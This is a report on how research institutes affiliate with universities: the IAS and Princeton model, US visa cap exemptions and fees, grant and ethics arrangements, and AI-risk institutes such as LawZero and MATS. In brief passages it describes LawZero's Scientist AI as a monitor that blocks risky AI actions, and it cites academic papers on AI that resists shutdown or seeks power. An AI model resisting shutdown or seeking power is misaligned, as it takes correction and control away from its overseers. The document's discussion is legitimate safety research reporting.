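Many people thought Einstein worked for Princeton University because he lived in Princeton and had an office on the campus for six years. That was enough to confuse them, even without the university's name in the Institute's title or its crest on a letterhead. The university gained the most from the mistake, since it got credit for a physicist whose salary it never paid. An institute less famous than a neighbouring university should expect the university to get credit for the institute's best work too. The university may also receive complaints about people it did not hire and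 cannot dismiss. Since the two have no formal affiliation, neither can clear up the confusion by ending one.

### What the neighbours exchange now

Professors at the Institute for Advanced Study who miss having students can teach or advise at Princeton University, according to a column in the Princeton Alumni Weekly. The physicist Freeman Dyson, for example, advised an undergraduate who became known as the "A-Bomb Kid" for designing a nuclear weapon on paper. Many of the Institute's visiting Members come from the university's faculty, and the Institute provides speakers for the university's symposia.

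The Institute also relies on the university's library, so it does not have to build a comparable one. In return for access, it gave half a million dollars, about a tenth of the cost, towards the Firestone Library, which opened in 1948. The two institutions must have agreed those terms, so "no formal links" seems to mean only that neither has a right to a say in the other's hiring, budget or academic matters.

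In practice they have sometimes consulted each other anyway. In a January 1935 letter, summarised in Stern's notes (*Beatrice Stern research files*), Dodds reported to Flexner on talks with Princeton's economists about the Institute's plan to hire another economist, Winfield Riefler. Princeton could not veto Riefler, but after the quarrel over the mathematicians, Flexner had good reason to ask.

Many of the other ties depend on individuals. Caroline Walker Bynum, a historian who had come to the Institute from Columbia University, told The Daily Princetonian in 2003 that she enjoyed Princeton's concerts and poetry readings and would like to teach its undergraduates. She had just lectured in its medieval studies series. She named the shortage of parking as the obstacle to closer relations.

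### How a visiting membership works

Flexner took the model from the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research in New York, which had a small permanent staff and a larger group of researchers who already had their doctorates. He refused to let the new Institute award degrees or, with rare exceptions, admit anyone still working toward one. He told Veblen that otherwise the Institute might as well give its money to Princeton. The Institute therefore did not need a degree partnership like the one Perimeter needs with Waterloo.

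The mathematics professors met three or four times a semester to choose visitors and divide up a stipend fund of $30,000 a year, twice Veblen's salary. Time reported 16 students in the autumn of 1933, all with doctorates, who paid $100 for a six-month year.

To attract junior faculty, who were usually too junior for a sabbatical, Veblen wrote to university departments offering to pay half the salary of an assistant or associate professor for a year at the Institute. The universities would presumably pay the other half and find someone to cover the teaching. Flexner at first disliked subsidising universities as rich as Harvard and Yale, but later argued that a free year early in a career was worth more than a sabbatical late in one.

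The Institute also wanted the university to keep the visitor's job open. Marston Morse, a Harvard mathematician, liked the scheme but could not promise that the department would keep a young instructor for another year. The instructor did not come to the Institute.

This condition protected visitors and freed the Institute from having to find them jobs when the year was over. It could do little for a visitor with no post to return to. Leopold Infeld, a Polish physicist, worked with Einstein in 1936-37 on less than half the usual grant. Einstein asked the other professors to support Infeld for a second year, which would have cost $600, but they refused, citing a lack of money. According to Stern, Infeld could not go back to Poland and had no prospect of a job in America.

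Flexner was wary of giving visitors a title. In a January 1933 letter to Veblen, quoted in Stern's research files, he accepted that calling them "associates" might improve their prospects when they left, but doubted that the Institute should help them in this way. He preferred to list them as receiving "grants in aid", so that readers would understand that the rest of their income came from elsewhere. The Institute soon began calling them Members, and people now put the title on their CVs as a distinction.

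The arrangement has changed little. Each of the Institute's four schools handles its own applications. Most Members receive a stipend from the Institute, while others bring money from their home institutions or from foreign governments. They generally stay for a term or an academic year, though some stay longer. In 2003 the Institute had 169 apartments for scholars and their families, and there was a nursery school next to the grounds. This presumably makes it easier to leave home for a year.

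The Institute has about seven Members for every permanent professor, so most of the people who can describe it from experience work somewhere else. The Los Angeles Times' *Scholars Nurture Einstein’s Legacy at Institute* quotes Oppenheimer as saying that the Institute's immediate effects were "in knowledge and in men", and that both made their way into the wider scholarly world. A Member who has gone home may recommend the Institute to a student or cite someone they met there. The home university has also shown some confidence in the Institute by holding the Member's job open, though, as with Santa Fe's external professors, this is weak evidence of approval.

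The Institute for Advanced Study counts 36 Nobel laureates among its past and present professors, Members and long-term visitors, and 46 of the first 64 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. These totals include people who did their prize-winning work elsewhere or came only after they were famous. They are good evidence that the Institute can attract outstanding people, but much weaker evidence that a year there improved anyone's work.

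Some contemporaries doubted that it would. The historian Charles Beard warned Flexner in 1931 that scholars left entirely to themselves risked "intellectual death", as had happened in many comfortable medieval monasteries. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took his doctorate at Princeton, thought that people with nothing to do but think would feel guilty when no ideas came. The steady arrival of new Members and the option of teaching at the university partly remedy these problems. Both objections apply much more to the permanent professors than to a visitor who will be teaching again the following autumn.

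### Could an unknown institute copy it?

The Institute began with an endowment of $5 million, and Time's *Aydelotte for Flexner* reported that it had gained another $3 million by 1939. At a return of 5%, the original sum would have produced $250,000 a year, and paying five professors and the mathematical visitors would have used less than half of that. The Institute had this money during the Depression, when universities were short of it. An institute that depends on two- or three-year grants could still invite visitors, but it could not easily promise a professor a salary and pension for life.

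The famous first hires would be even harder to reproduce. Flexner later wrote that the Institute had to start with a group distinguished enough to attract other mathematicians' attention at once. He worked hard to recruit them, but Einstein and Weyl were available largely because of what was happening in Germany. The university's reputation also helped. The university had given Einstein an honorary degree in 1921 and had already employed Weyl for a year.

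Being near the university helped the Institute because Princeton already had an active mathematics department. Before the Institute existed, that department attracted more holders of National Research Council fellowships, the main American awards for young researchers, than any other in the country. An institute beside a university where nobody worked on its subject would get access to a library and perhaps a few interested students, but it would have to find colleagues elsewhere, and visitors would have less reason to come.

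According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly column, there are eight other versions of the Institute around the world. The design can evidently be used elsewhere, but the count doesn't include failed attempts or show how much money the eight started with.

The visiting scheme is the easiest part to copy, and some AI-risk institutes already offer visiting fellowships. An unknown institute could offer early-career researchers half a salary, as Veblen did, and ask their universities to promise in writing to take them back. A researcher risks much less by spending a year at an obscure institute than by moving there permanently. The institute would still need at least one person whom visitors wanted to work with. If it hired that person from a nearby university, that university might be less forgiving than Princeton was.

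## Affiliation agreements and the legal rights they carry

The Institute for Advanced Study operates without a formal link to Princeton University, but younger institutes often want a written contract with a university. A contract settles practical questions, and a visa office or funder may ask to see one. An institute can check its legal rights by reading the rules, but it can't easily check how a university's name affects its reputation.

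### What an agreement contains

Affiliation agreements vary a lot in length, but most cover the same practical matters:

- **Name.** The university allows the institute to call itself affiliated, usually in agreed wording, and keeps the right to withdraw permission. Use of the logo often needs separate consent.
- **Access.** The agreement lists the libraries, laboratories and computers that institute staff may use, and who pays. A university's contracts with publishers and software companies often cover only its own people, so institute researchers may still need a visitor's or adjunct post to use them.
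- **Ethics review.** The two sides decide whose committee will review studies that involve people, and who handles complaints.
- **Liability.** Each side normally insures its own staff and answers for their mistakes. This matters when a student has an accident in the institute's building.
- **Term and termination.** The agreement runs for a fixed number of years, and either side can end it early by giving notice. A careful one also protects students who are halfway through a degree and projects that still have grant money to spend.

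The term and termination clause is easy to neglect while the partners get along, and the Balsillie School's partners did not plan for how their partnership might end even after their dispute.

Governments and funders decide who has a right to visas and grants, and they set their own criteria. An affiliation agreement that suits both the institute and the university can still fail to meet them.

### The American visa exemption

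The H-1B is the main American work visa for graduates in specialised jobs. The government offers 65,000 a year, and another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. For fiscal year 2026 employers submitted more than 350,000 registrations, according to the law firm Klasko, and a lottery selected about 35% of them. (That is more than the number of visas, presumably because some of the people selected never receive one.)

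Universities and some non-profits can avoid the lottery. According to SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, Congress exempted them from the annual limit, or "cap", in 2000 to give them reliable access to foreign professionals. The law firm Duane Morris notes that they can also apply at any time of year, while other employers have to wait for the annual round.

An independent institute can qualify as a non-profit affiliated with a university or as a non-profit research organisation. The regulation, reproduced in NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(h)*, recognises four kinds of affiliation. Under three of them, a non-profit counts if it shares ownership or a controlling board with a university, if a university operates it, or if it is attached to one as a member, branch, cooperative or subsidiary. Most independent institutes would fail these three tests, which cover bodies that a university controls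 or partly absorbs.

The other kind of affiliation is a formal written agreement, which the government added to the regulation in 2016, according to Mintz's *DHS Codifies and Clarifies the Parameters of Cap-Exempt H-1B Employment* (2016). The agreement must set up an "active working relationship" for research or education, and one of the non-profit's fundamental activities must be to contribute directly to the university's research or education mission. A contract that only lets an institute use the university's name would not be enough. Shared projects, student supervision or regular teaching would be much better evidence.

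An affiliation agreement does not always exempt a non-profit from the cap. One non-profit that applied under the fiscal 2016 cap had an "educational affiliation agreement" with a university for clinical training, but an appeal decision reposted by MeritDraft rejected its claim to be exempt. The case arose before the 2016 change, so the same non-profit might succeed today, though it would still have to show what it did for the university.

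The H-1B regulation takes its definition of a university from American higher-education law, which covers accredited public and non-profit institutions in the United States, regardless of prestige. A small state college therefore counts as much as Harvard. An institute affiliated only with Oxford might gain a good deal of credibility and still have to enter the visa lottery.

### Qualifying without a university

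The exemption for research organisations requires no university link. A non-profit previously had to be "primarily engaged" in research or have research as its primary mission. The Department of Homeland Security's *Modernizing H-1B Requirements, Providing Flexibility in the F-1 Program* (2024) relaxed this requirement from 17 January 2025. Research now has to be only "a fundamental activity", and an organisation may have several fundamental activities.

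The new wording helps institutes that train newcomers, advise governments or campaign as well as doing research. Under the old wording, an official could have decided that a think tank with a large training programme was mainly a school. The new wording sets no minimum share of staff time or spending, so an institute with a mixed programme has a stronger case but can't be sure it will succeed.

The definition of research includes the social sciences and humanities, basic research with no application in mind, and applied research that meets a specific need. Designing, analysing and directing other people's research also counts if the organisation does it throughout the project and on an ongoing basis. A grantmaker that only sends money to scientists would probably struggle to meet that condition.

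Both exemptions require the US tax authority to have recognised the non-profit as tax-exempt under the provisions for charities, social-welfare organisations or business associations. A new institute still waiting for that decision does not qualify, even with a signed university agreement.

### The fees of 2025 and 2026

Employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in fees for an H-1B worker until September 2025, when President Trump issued a proclamation that added $100,000. The American Immigration Council's *USCIS Implements the H-1B Proclamation $100,000 Fee* describes how US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides H-1B petitions, required employers to pay the new fee before filing.

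Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) explains that the H-1B fee mainly affects people hired from outside the United States. It does not apply to people who switch to H-1B status from inside the country, move between H-1B employers or extend their stay. Employers can ask USCIS to waive the fee if the person's work serves the national interest. There is no exception for cap-exempt employers, so neither an affiliation agreement nor research status frees an institute from paying.

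In June 2026, in a case brought by 20 states, federal judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, holding that it was a tax Congress had never authorised (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). An appeals court declined in July to suspend the ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). A judge in California also struck down the policies implementing the fee because the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedure (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

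The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026) nevertheless renewed the restriction on 18 September 2026, extending it until 21 September 2027. The renewal did not lift the court's block, but the fee could return if the government wins its appeal.

A separate proposal would make exemption from the cap far more valuable. In August 2026, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition subject to the cap, on top of existing fees. Most petitions from exempt employers would not incur the new fee. If DHS adopts the proposal, an exempt institute that hires three foreign researchers would save about $310,000, which could pay for another researcher.

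A larger saving makes it more tempting to arrange an affiliation purely for visas. Klasko reports that technology and life-science companies increasingly structure jobs through universities, non-profit research organisations and hospitals to avoid the visa lottery. This can be legal, but it gives officials a reason to examine all affiliation agreements more closely, including those of institutes that really do work with a university.

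### One institute hires one researcher

Suppose a tax-exempt American institute wants to hire an Indian computer scientist with a doctorate to study whether AI systems deceive their users. The institute must have a genuine job to offer, a legal presence in the United States and a tax number. The job must normally require a degree in a directly related subject. Before filing its petition, the institute must have the Department of Labor certify a labor condition application. USCIS can visit the office to check the facts and may refuse the petition if it cannot verify them.

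| The institute's position | What it must show to avoid the cap | Lottery | Proposed $103,265 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does research, has no agreement | Research is a fundamental activity | No | No |
| Mainly trains people, has an agreement | An active working relationship, and a fundamental activity that directly serves the university's mission | No | No |
| Does not qualify, but the researcher works at least half the time for a university | The researcher's duties there directly further education or research | No | Probably not |
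| Has none of these | It cannot avoid the cap | Yes | Yes |

If the institute publishes studies and employs several researchers, it should qualify without an agreement. It would support its petition with its tax letter, publications, budget and job descriptions. An agreement would give it a second argument if an official doubted that its reports were research. An institute that mostly runs courses may need the agreement to qualify, and the agreement would help only if the courses also serve the university.

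Joint appointments can also exempt a researcher from the H-1B cap. A researcher whose direct employer is not exempt can still qualify by spending at least half of their working time on duties that further a university's education or research. Remote work counts, because USCIS considers the duties and not where they are performed. Alternatively, the university can hire the researcher first, and the institute can then petition for a concurrent job. The institute's petition cannot outlast the university's, and if the university job ends early, the researcher normally becomes subject to the cap.

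The $100,000 fee, if it returned, would also depend on where the researcher lives. The institute would probably have to pay it to bring the researcher from India, with or without an agreement. It would not owe the fee for someone finishing a doctorate at an American university who could switch status without leaving the country. Such graduates can often work first under Optional Practical Training, a scheme for foreign students, while their employer enters them in the lottery. But in October 2026, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed a $70,000 fee for an initial period of this training, which would make waiting for a better lottery result expensive too.

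The H-1B cap exemption depends on the job and does not follow a researcher to a company that is subject to the cap. If an institute qualifies only through its affiliation agreement and the university ends that agreement, the jobs become subject to the cap and USCIS may revoke the institute's petitions. A university could unintentionally put the visas of the institute's foreign staff at risk this way. The institute should ask for a notice period long enough to find another basis for those visas, and should claim the exemption through its own status as a research organization wherever it can.

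Officials can also reconsider an approved exemption when an institute applies to extend a researcher's stay. The 2025 rules generally required officials to defer to earlier decisions when the employer, worker and facts were unchanged. Law360's *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions* reports that USCIS wants to remove that requirement. An institute might then have to prove its exemption again for each extension.

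### Research grants in Canada and Britain

The main grants for long-term research from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) have traditionally gone to people with an academic appointment at an eligible university or college, which administers the money. The appointment must allow them to do independent research and supervise students. An institute's researchers can therefore apply if a university gives them a suitable appointment, which is one reason Perimeter's physicists hold adjunct posts.

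A general affiliation agreement doesn't by itself give the institute's scientists the university appointments they need to apply for these grants, even if the two organisations share a library, a logo and a lecture series. A purely honorary title may not be enough either. Relying on appointments also gives the university some power over the institute, since it can decline to renew one and leave the researcher unable to apply again. Institutes that expect to depend on these grants should negotiate the appointments along with the agreement.

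In Britain, the research councils grant funding eligibility to organisations. A body outside the university system can apply for recognition as an independent research organisation. Once it is recognised, its staff can seek many of the same grants as university researchers without holding a university title. Museums such as the British Museum have this status. The councils expect an applicant to have its own research capacity and be able to lead substantial projects.

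Recognition suits an established institute better than a new one. A charity with four researchers and one short-term grant would probably struggle to show that it could lead a national programme. It could still join a university-led project, but the university would normally hold the grant and pass on the institute's share. In Britain, a large institute can therefore use recognition to do without universities, but a small one may need them as much as it would in Canada.

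Some public funding schemes, such as Australia's overhead scheme for medical institutes, are open only to institutes that universities don't control. An institute could lose that funding by giving a university too many board seats in return for closer ties.

### Ethics review and computing

Studies of people usually need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. An AI-risk institute might need this approval to test whether a chatbot can persuade volunteers of a false belief. US federal rules require review of most government-funded research on people, whether or not a university conducts it. These rules may not apply to a privately funded institute, but many journals will reject its paper without evidence of review or a formal exemption.

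An institute without its own ethics review board can pay a commercial one or arrange to rely on a university's. The university's board may be cheaper and will often know the research methods better, but it may give priority to its own professors. If one of those professors joins the study, the university will probably want to review it even when another board has approved it. An affiliation agreement can name the lead board and specify who reports problems, which avoids two reviews with conflicting demands.

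An institute's access to a university's computers depends mostly on its contract. The agreement should specify how much processor time the institute gets, whether its staff can log in without a university post, and what happens when the university's own researchers want the same machines. It should also specify who may see the data and who owns the software that institute staff write there. If it grants only "access to computing facilities", without an amount, institute staff could face long waits to use the machines.

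## How AI-risk institutes are tied to universities

AI-risk institutes tend to be tied to universities through people more than through contracts. A professor may found or lead the institute, or a group of academics may visit for a few months, without the two organisations signing an agreement that a visa office would accept. LawZero, in Montreal, has some of the closest academic ties, but its main partner is another research institute rather than a university.

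### LawZero and Mila

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, launched LawZero on 3 June 2025. LawZero (2025) said it chose non-profit status to be "insulated from market and government pressures". It is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to predict and explain events without pursuing goals. Such a system could estimate how likely another AI's action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

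LawZero began as a project inside Mila, Quebec's AI institute, another non-profit that Bengio founded. Pierre-Luc St-Charles, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at Mila, joined LawZero in 2024, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Pierre-Luc St-Charles*. LawZero therefore had staff at least five months before the public heard of it.

Mila depends heavily on several universities, though it isn't one itself. Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* traces the institute's origins to a collaboration between the Université de Montréal and McGill University, and reports 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers. The professors hold university posts, and universities award the students' degrees. Mila's *Board of Directors* lists at least five people with senior university roles, including the chancellor of McGill, who chairs the board, and the president of Polytechnique Montréal.

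LawZero calls Mila its "operating partner". According to *Finance Manager*, LawZero's advertisement for a post in Montreal, Mila's shared finance team runs LawZero's payroll, pays its bills and does some of its accounting and budgeting under a service agreement. The new manager will check the monthly statements that Mila's team prepares and report to LawZero's own senior director of finance.

A young institute can hire people much sooner if it can use another organisation's payroll system. Unlike a hosted centre, LawZero buys such services as a customer, so it could in principle switch providers or do the work itself. The advertisement suggests that it is already building its own finance staff.

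In January 2026 LawZero (2026) named a board of six, chaired by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation. The other members were Bengio, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce, and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. LawZero mentioned a current university post only when introducing Bengio. An Australian institute would not count as independent if a university held a majority on its board, and no university comes close to that at LawZero.

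Mila has more influence over LawZero than any university does. Pisano sits on LawZero's board. LawZero's general counsel and board secretary, Justine Gauthier, was previously responsible for legal affairs and corporate governance at Mila, according to LawZero's *Justine Gauthier*. If the two institutes disagreed about the service agreement, Pisano would have duties to both.

### Bengio's posts and students

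Yoshua Bengio announced in March 2025 that he would step down as Mila's scientific director and become its scientific adviser. Mila said the change would give him more time for AI safety research and international policy. He kept his university post, and his website lists him as a full professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and as co-president and scientific director of LawZero. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post under the national AI strategy.

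The other co-president, Sam Ramadori, used to run BrainBox AI, a company whose software makes buildings more energy-efficient. He runs LawZero's operations while Bengio leads the science. This should help with the main weakness of joint appointments, which is that they divide a professor's time, though Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and advises the United Nations.

Bengio holds posts at both LawZero and the Université de Montréal, but this joint appointment is very different from those at the Whitehead Institute, where MIT helps choose each scientist. The Université de Montréal employed Bengio long before LawZero existed, so readers can infer the university's opinion of him from his title there, but very little about LawZero.

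The title may not add much to Bengio's own credibility either. Mila reports that in 2025 he became the first living scientist with more than a million citations on Google Scholar. Judging by the experiment with the Nobel laureate's paper, Bengio's name probably adds far more to LawZero's credibility than his university's does.

Bengio's university post gives him access to students. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio* lists eight doctoral students, seven at the Université de Montréal and one at McGill, as well as four postdoctoral researchers at the Université de Montréal. Another professor is the principal supervisor for half of the doctoral students. These students belong to Bengio's academic group and aren't necessarily working for LawZero. His listed research topics also include molecular modelling and computational neuroscience, which have little to do with AI risk.

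LawZero has its own interns, but they are not there to earn a degree. Its advertisement for an *ML Developer Intern (Applied Research)* reads like one for a junior engineering job. LawZero asks for people who already have a degree in computing, plus either an advanced degree in machine learning or equivalent work experience. The interns build data sets and software for applying Scientist AI to practical problems.

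### The addresses on a LawZero paper

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that Scientist AI would be safe, and its author list shows LawZero's academic ties in more detail. Ten of its sixteen authors give LawZero as an address.

| Address given | Number of authors |
|---|---|
| LawZero and a university | 3 |
| LawZero and Mila, but no university | 1 |
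| LawZero alone | 6 |
| A university, but not LawZero | 3 |
| Neither | 3 |

Bengio and Oliver Richardson, of the Université de Montréal, and Adam Oberman, of McGill, list both LawZero and university addresses. Three other authors, from Berkeley, Oxford and Charles University in Prague, list a university alone or with an organisation other than LawZero. Most of the LawZero authors list no university address, so the institute employs a core of its own researchers, as the Turing's critics thought an institute should.

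The university affiliations matter because outsiders can't yet test the system that Bengio and colleagues propose. They would train a predictor only to match the evidence in a fixed set of data, and never reward it for what happens after someone acts on its answers. They argue that such a predictor could cause serious harm only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training would give it no direct reason to do so. They prove that a dangerous result is improbable if certain assumptions hold. But for one essential stage, labelling the source material, they specify only the requirements and not a finished method.

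Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, readers have to judge LawZero by its mathematics and the people who wrote it. Ibrahim and colleagues' study of borderline conference papers suggests that a co-author from a leading computer-science department may help a little when reviewers are undecided. LawZero can get this advantage by writing a paper with someone at Berkeley, without any agreement with the university.

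LawZero's *Team* also lists people whose main jobs are elsewhere, including professors at the Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal, Toronto and Stanford, a postdoctoral fellow at Berkeley, and the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These people may be advisers rather than employees, so the list is weaker evidence of joint appointments than the addresses on the paper.

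### Who pays for LawZero

LawZero started with about US$30 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that Bengio expected this to last about 18 months and that LawZero had 15 staff. The early donors included the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, which had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute.

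That August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. It didn't disclose the amount, but The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported that LawZero had raised more than US$35 million in total.

Governments then became much more important to LawZero. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September the two countries announced joint funding for LawZero. News outlets reported that it had secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) described a commitment of "up to" that amount, so the final sum could be smaller.

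Even so, the maximum is more than seven times the roughly C$40 million (US$30 million) LawZero had at its launch. The announcement came about three months before that original funding was due to run out. The new money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

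LawZero has named no university among its funders. Its computing will come from two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, with which Mila had announced a $250 million research hub a year earlier. LawZero therefore gets its money, computing and administration without a university, and universities mainly contribute people.

Bengio's professorship may have reassured the two governments, but they had other reasons to fund LawZero. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and help it build AI "on Canadian terms". The two governments are now LawZero's largest known backers, although it chose its legal form partly to keep governments at a distance.

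Outsiders sometimes credit the wrong institution, as they did with Einstein and Princeton. Be Giant wrote in an article's subtitle that Mila was building the new system, though the article itself correctly named LawZero. The article doesn't mention the Université de Montréal, which employs LawZero's founder. Mila also lists LawZero's launch among its own achievements for the year.

### Transluce and its founders

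Transluce is an independent non-profit laboratory that builds tools for examining how AI models work and behave. Jacob Steinhardt, an assistant professor at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT, announced it in October 2024. Steinhardt became its chief executive.

Neither Berkeley nor MIT owns Transluce or appoints its leaders. Transluce got two founders with academic records and contacts from the universities, much as the Institute for Advanced Study got its first mathematicians from Princeton. The laboratory's stated aim is to develop open tools that the public can use to hold AI developers to account. Independence from those companies helps with that aim, and a university post is one way for a founder to show a career outside them.

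A university laboratory could have done some of this work, but good software tools need engineers who maintain them for years. An independent laboratory can employ those engineers, whereas a professor's group is mostly students who leave when they graduate.

Transluce's chief executive is also on LawZero's team list. AI-risk institutes can therefore meet academics through one another, without each approaching a university separately.

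### Leaving Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a team in Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, led the team. GovAI left the institute in 2021 to become an independent non-profit.

The most likely reason GovAI became independent is the Faculty of Philosophy's freeze on hiring and fundraising, which had started the year before. GovAI studied how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and the subject was attracting money and recruits that GovAI could not easily accept inside the Faculty. As an independent body, it could take on political scientists, lawyers and economists without going through a philosophy faculty's appointment process.

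GovAI left its host university but kept working with academics. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, led its research on the economics of AI while he was a professor at the University of Virginia. GovAI also offers three-month fellowships to people early in their careers, which bring in new researchers without committing it to hire them permanently.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed three years after GovAI left, and GovAI continued. Independence protected GovAI from the Faculty's decision, but other teams might not do as well alone. Unlike a new institute, GovAI already had a reputation, built partly at Oxford, and donors who knew its work.

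### Philosophers at the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit in San Francisco directed by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. In 2023 it ran a philosophy fellowship for about seven months. The fellows were professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, including Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University, Simon Goldstein of the Australian Catholic University and Elliott Thornley of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

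The Center for AI Safety's fellowship for philosophers was a visiting arrangement like the one Veblen devised at Princeton. The center paid the fellows and brought them together while they remained affiliated with their own universities. This spared the center from having to persuade a philosophy department to create a post in AI safety. The philosophers also didn't have to risk their careers on a subject in which few departments were hiring.

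Several of the fellows then published papers on AI risk in academic journals. Thornley wrote about why it might be hard to design a capable AI that lets people shut it down. Another fellow, J. Dmitri Gallow, examined the claim that intelligent machines would seek power whatever their goals, and found the argument for it weaker than many people assume. Both papers appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, an established journal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in another journal that AI agents built on language models could lower the risk of catastrophe.

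The fellows did not simply repeat their host's warnings, which makes their papers more useful as evidence that the subject can withstand academic scrutiny. The fellowship's contribution is harder to judge, because its organisers chose people who already published regularly and were interested in AI. Some of the papers would probably have appeared anyway.

The Center for AI Safety has also given academic researchers free time on its computing cluster. Machine-learning students need thousands of processor-hours, which their departments often can't afford. The free computing gives academics a practical reason to deal with the institute even if they don't share its views about catastrophe.

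### MATS and the Stanford name

The training programme MATS started in 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of Stanford faculty and students. Its early name was SERI MATS. Most of its scholars spent their time in Berkeley, about an hour's drive from Stanford, and they did not become Stanford students.

MATS later dropped the Stanford initiative's initials from its name and became an independent non-profit. When it started, it had no alumni, so applicants and mentors had to judge it by its backers. Endorsement theory predicts that the Stanford name mattered less to them after a few rounds, because they could then see where alumni had found jobs.

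Losing the Stanford name did not noticeably hurt recruitment at MATS. Applications kept rising, though they might have risen under either name because interest in AI safety was growing quickly everywhere. MATS mentors now come from companies and independent institutes as well as universities, and include St-Charles of LawZero.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an independent charity that helps research groups inside universities. The mathematician Andrew Critch founded it in 2017. Despite its name, it is not part of the University of California, Berkeley.

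BERI exists because university groups can find donated money slow to spend, as the Future of Humanity Institute did. It deals with this in a few steps:

1. A university group that works on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, applies to collaborate.
2. If BERI accepts, the group's members can ask it for help with a particular task, such as editing, web design, equipment or a research assistant.
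3. BERI buys the service or hires the person itself, using money that it has raised from donors.
4. The group directs the day-to-day work but pays nothing, and the money never enters the university's accounts.

BERI's collaborators have included the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute. Each was a hosted centre, so its professors kept their university posts and students while BERI gave them some of the freedom of an independent institute. A gift to BERI can also fund more work than the same gift to a university that keeps part of it for overheads.

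Mila similarly handles LawZero's administration under a service agreement. But LawZero could replace Mila, whereas BERI's collaborators still depend on their universities, because BERI cannot create a professorship, admit a doctoral student or give its own employees the right to use a university's library or laboratory. Someone BERI hires for a group may need a visitor's post before they can work in the group's building.

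BERI also cannot protect a group from its host university. It could pay for an assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute during the hiring freeze, but it had no say when the Faculty let the remaining contracts lapse. The arrangement suits a centre that finds its university slow but otherwise gets along with it.

BERI has also helped projects that were hardly part of a university. Early grants for MATS went through BERI, a separate charity, although the programme had Stanford's initials in its name. Anyone who saw only the name would probably have guessed wrongly about who was responsible for the programme.

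### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows that an AI-risk institute can operate with almost no formal university affiliation. It is a non-profit based in Berkeley, but it has no institutional tie to the university there. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has no degree. The institute hired its own researchers, paid them from donations and published much of their work on its website and internet forums.

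MIRI's researchers still worked with individual academics, inviting mathematicians and computer scientists to workshops and sometimes writing papers with them. Nate Soares, who later became the institute's president, wrote a paper on decision theory with Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois. It appeared in 2020 in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most selective journals.

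That paper shows that an institute without a university can get its ideas through academic review. But the paper had a co-author who knew what philosophers expect, and most of MIRI's work never went through such review. Its researchers seem to have thought that writing for journals would take too much time from the problem itself. Academics who did not follow the forums could easily miss the work, or assume it would not have survived review.

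MIRI has since moved much of its effort from technical research to warning the public and policymakers. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers on the danger of superhuman AI.

### Why none of them offers a degree

No AI-risk institute appears to have a degree partnership like Perimeter's. Bengio's doctoral students are the nearest equivalent at LawZero, but they enrol at a university and a university professor supervises them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI also trains doctoral students, but it is part of Berkeley.

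LawZero could afford to run a master's program like Perimeter's. A year of support for all of Perimeter's master's students comes to about 0.3% of what Canada and Germany have offered. But LawZero would need staff to teach and examine for most of the year, when it wants them to build a working product. It can recruit from Mila's 1,222 student researchers without teaching any courses.

MATS and GovAI offer newcomers to AI safety a quicker option, about three months of supervised research. Many of the people they accept already have a degree or are working towards one. A short programme can change its topics every year as the technology changes, which a university curriculum can't easily do. But employers outside the field may not know what the certificate means, while they will recognise a master's from Waterloo.

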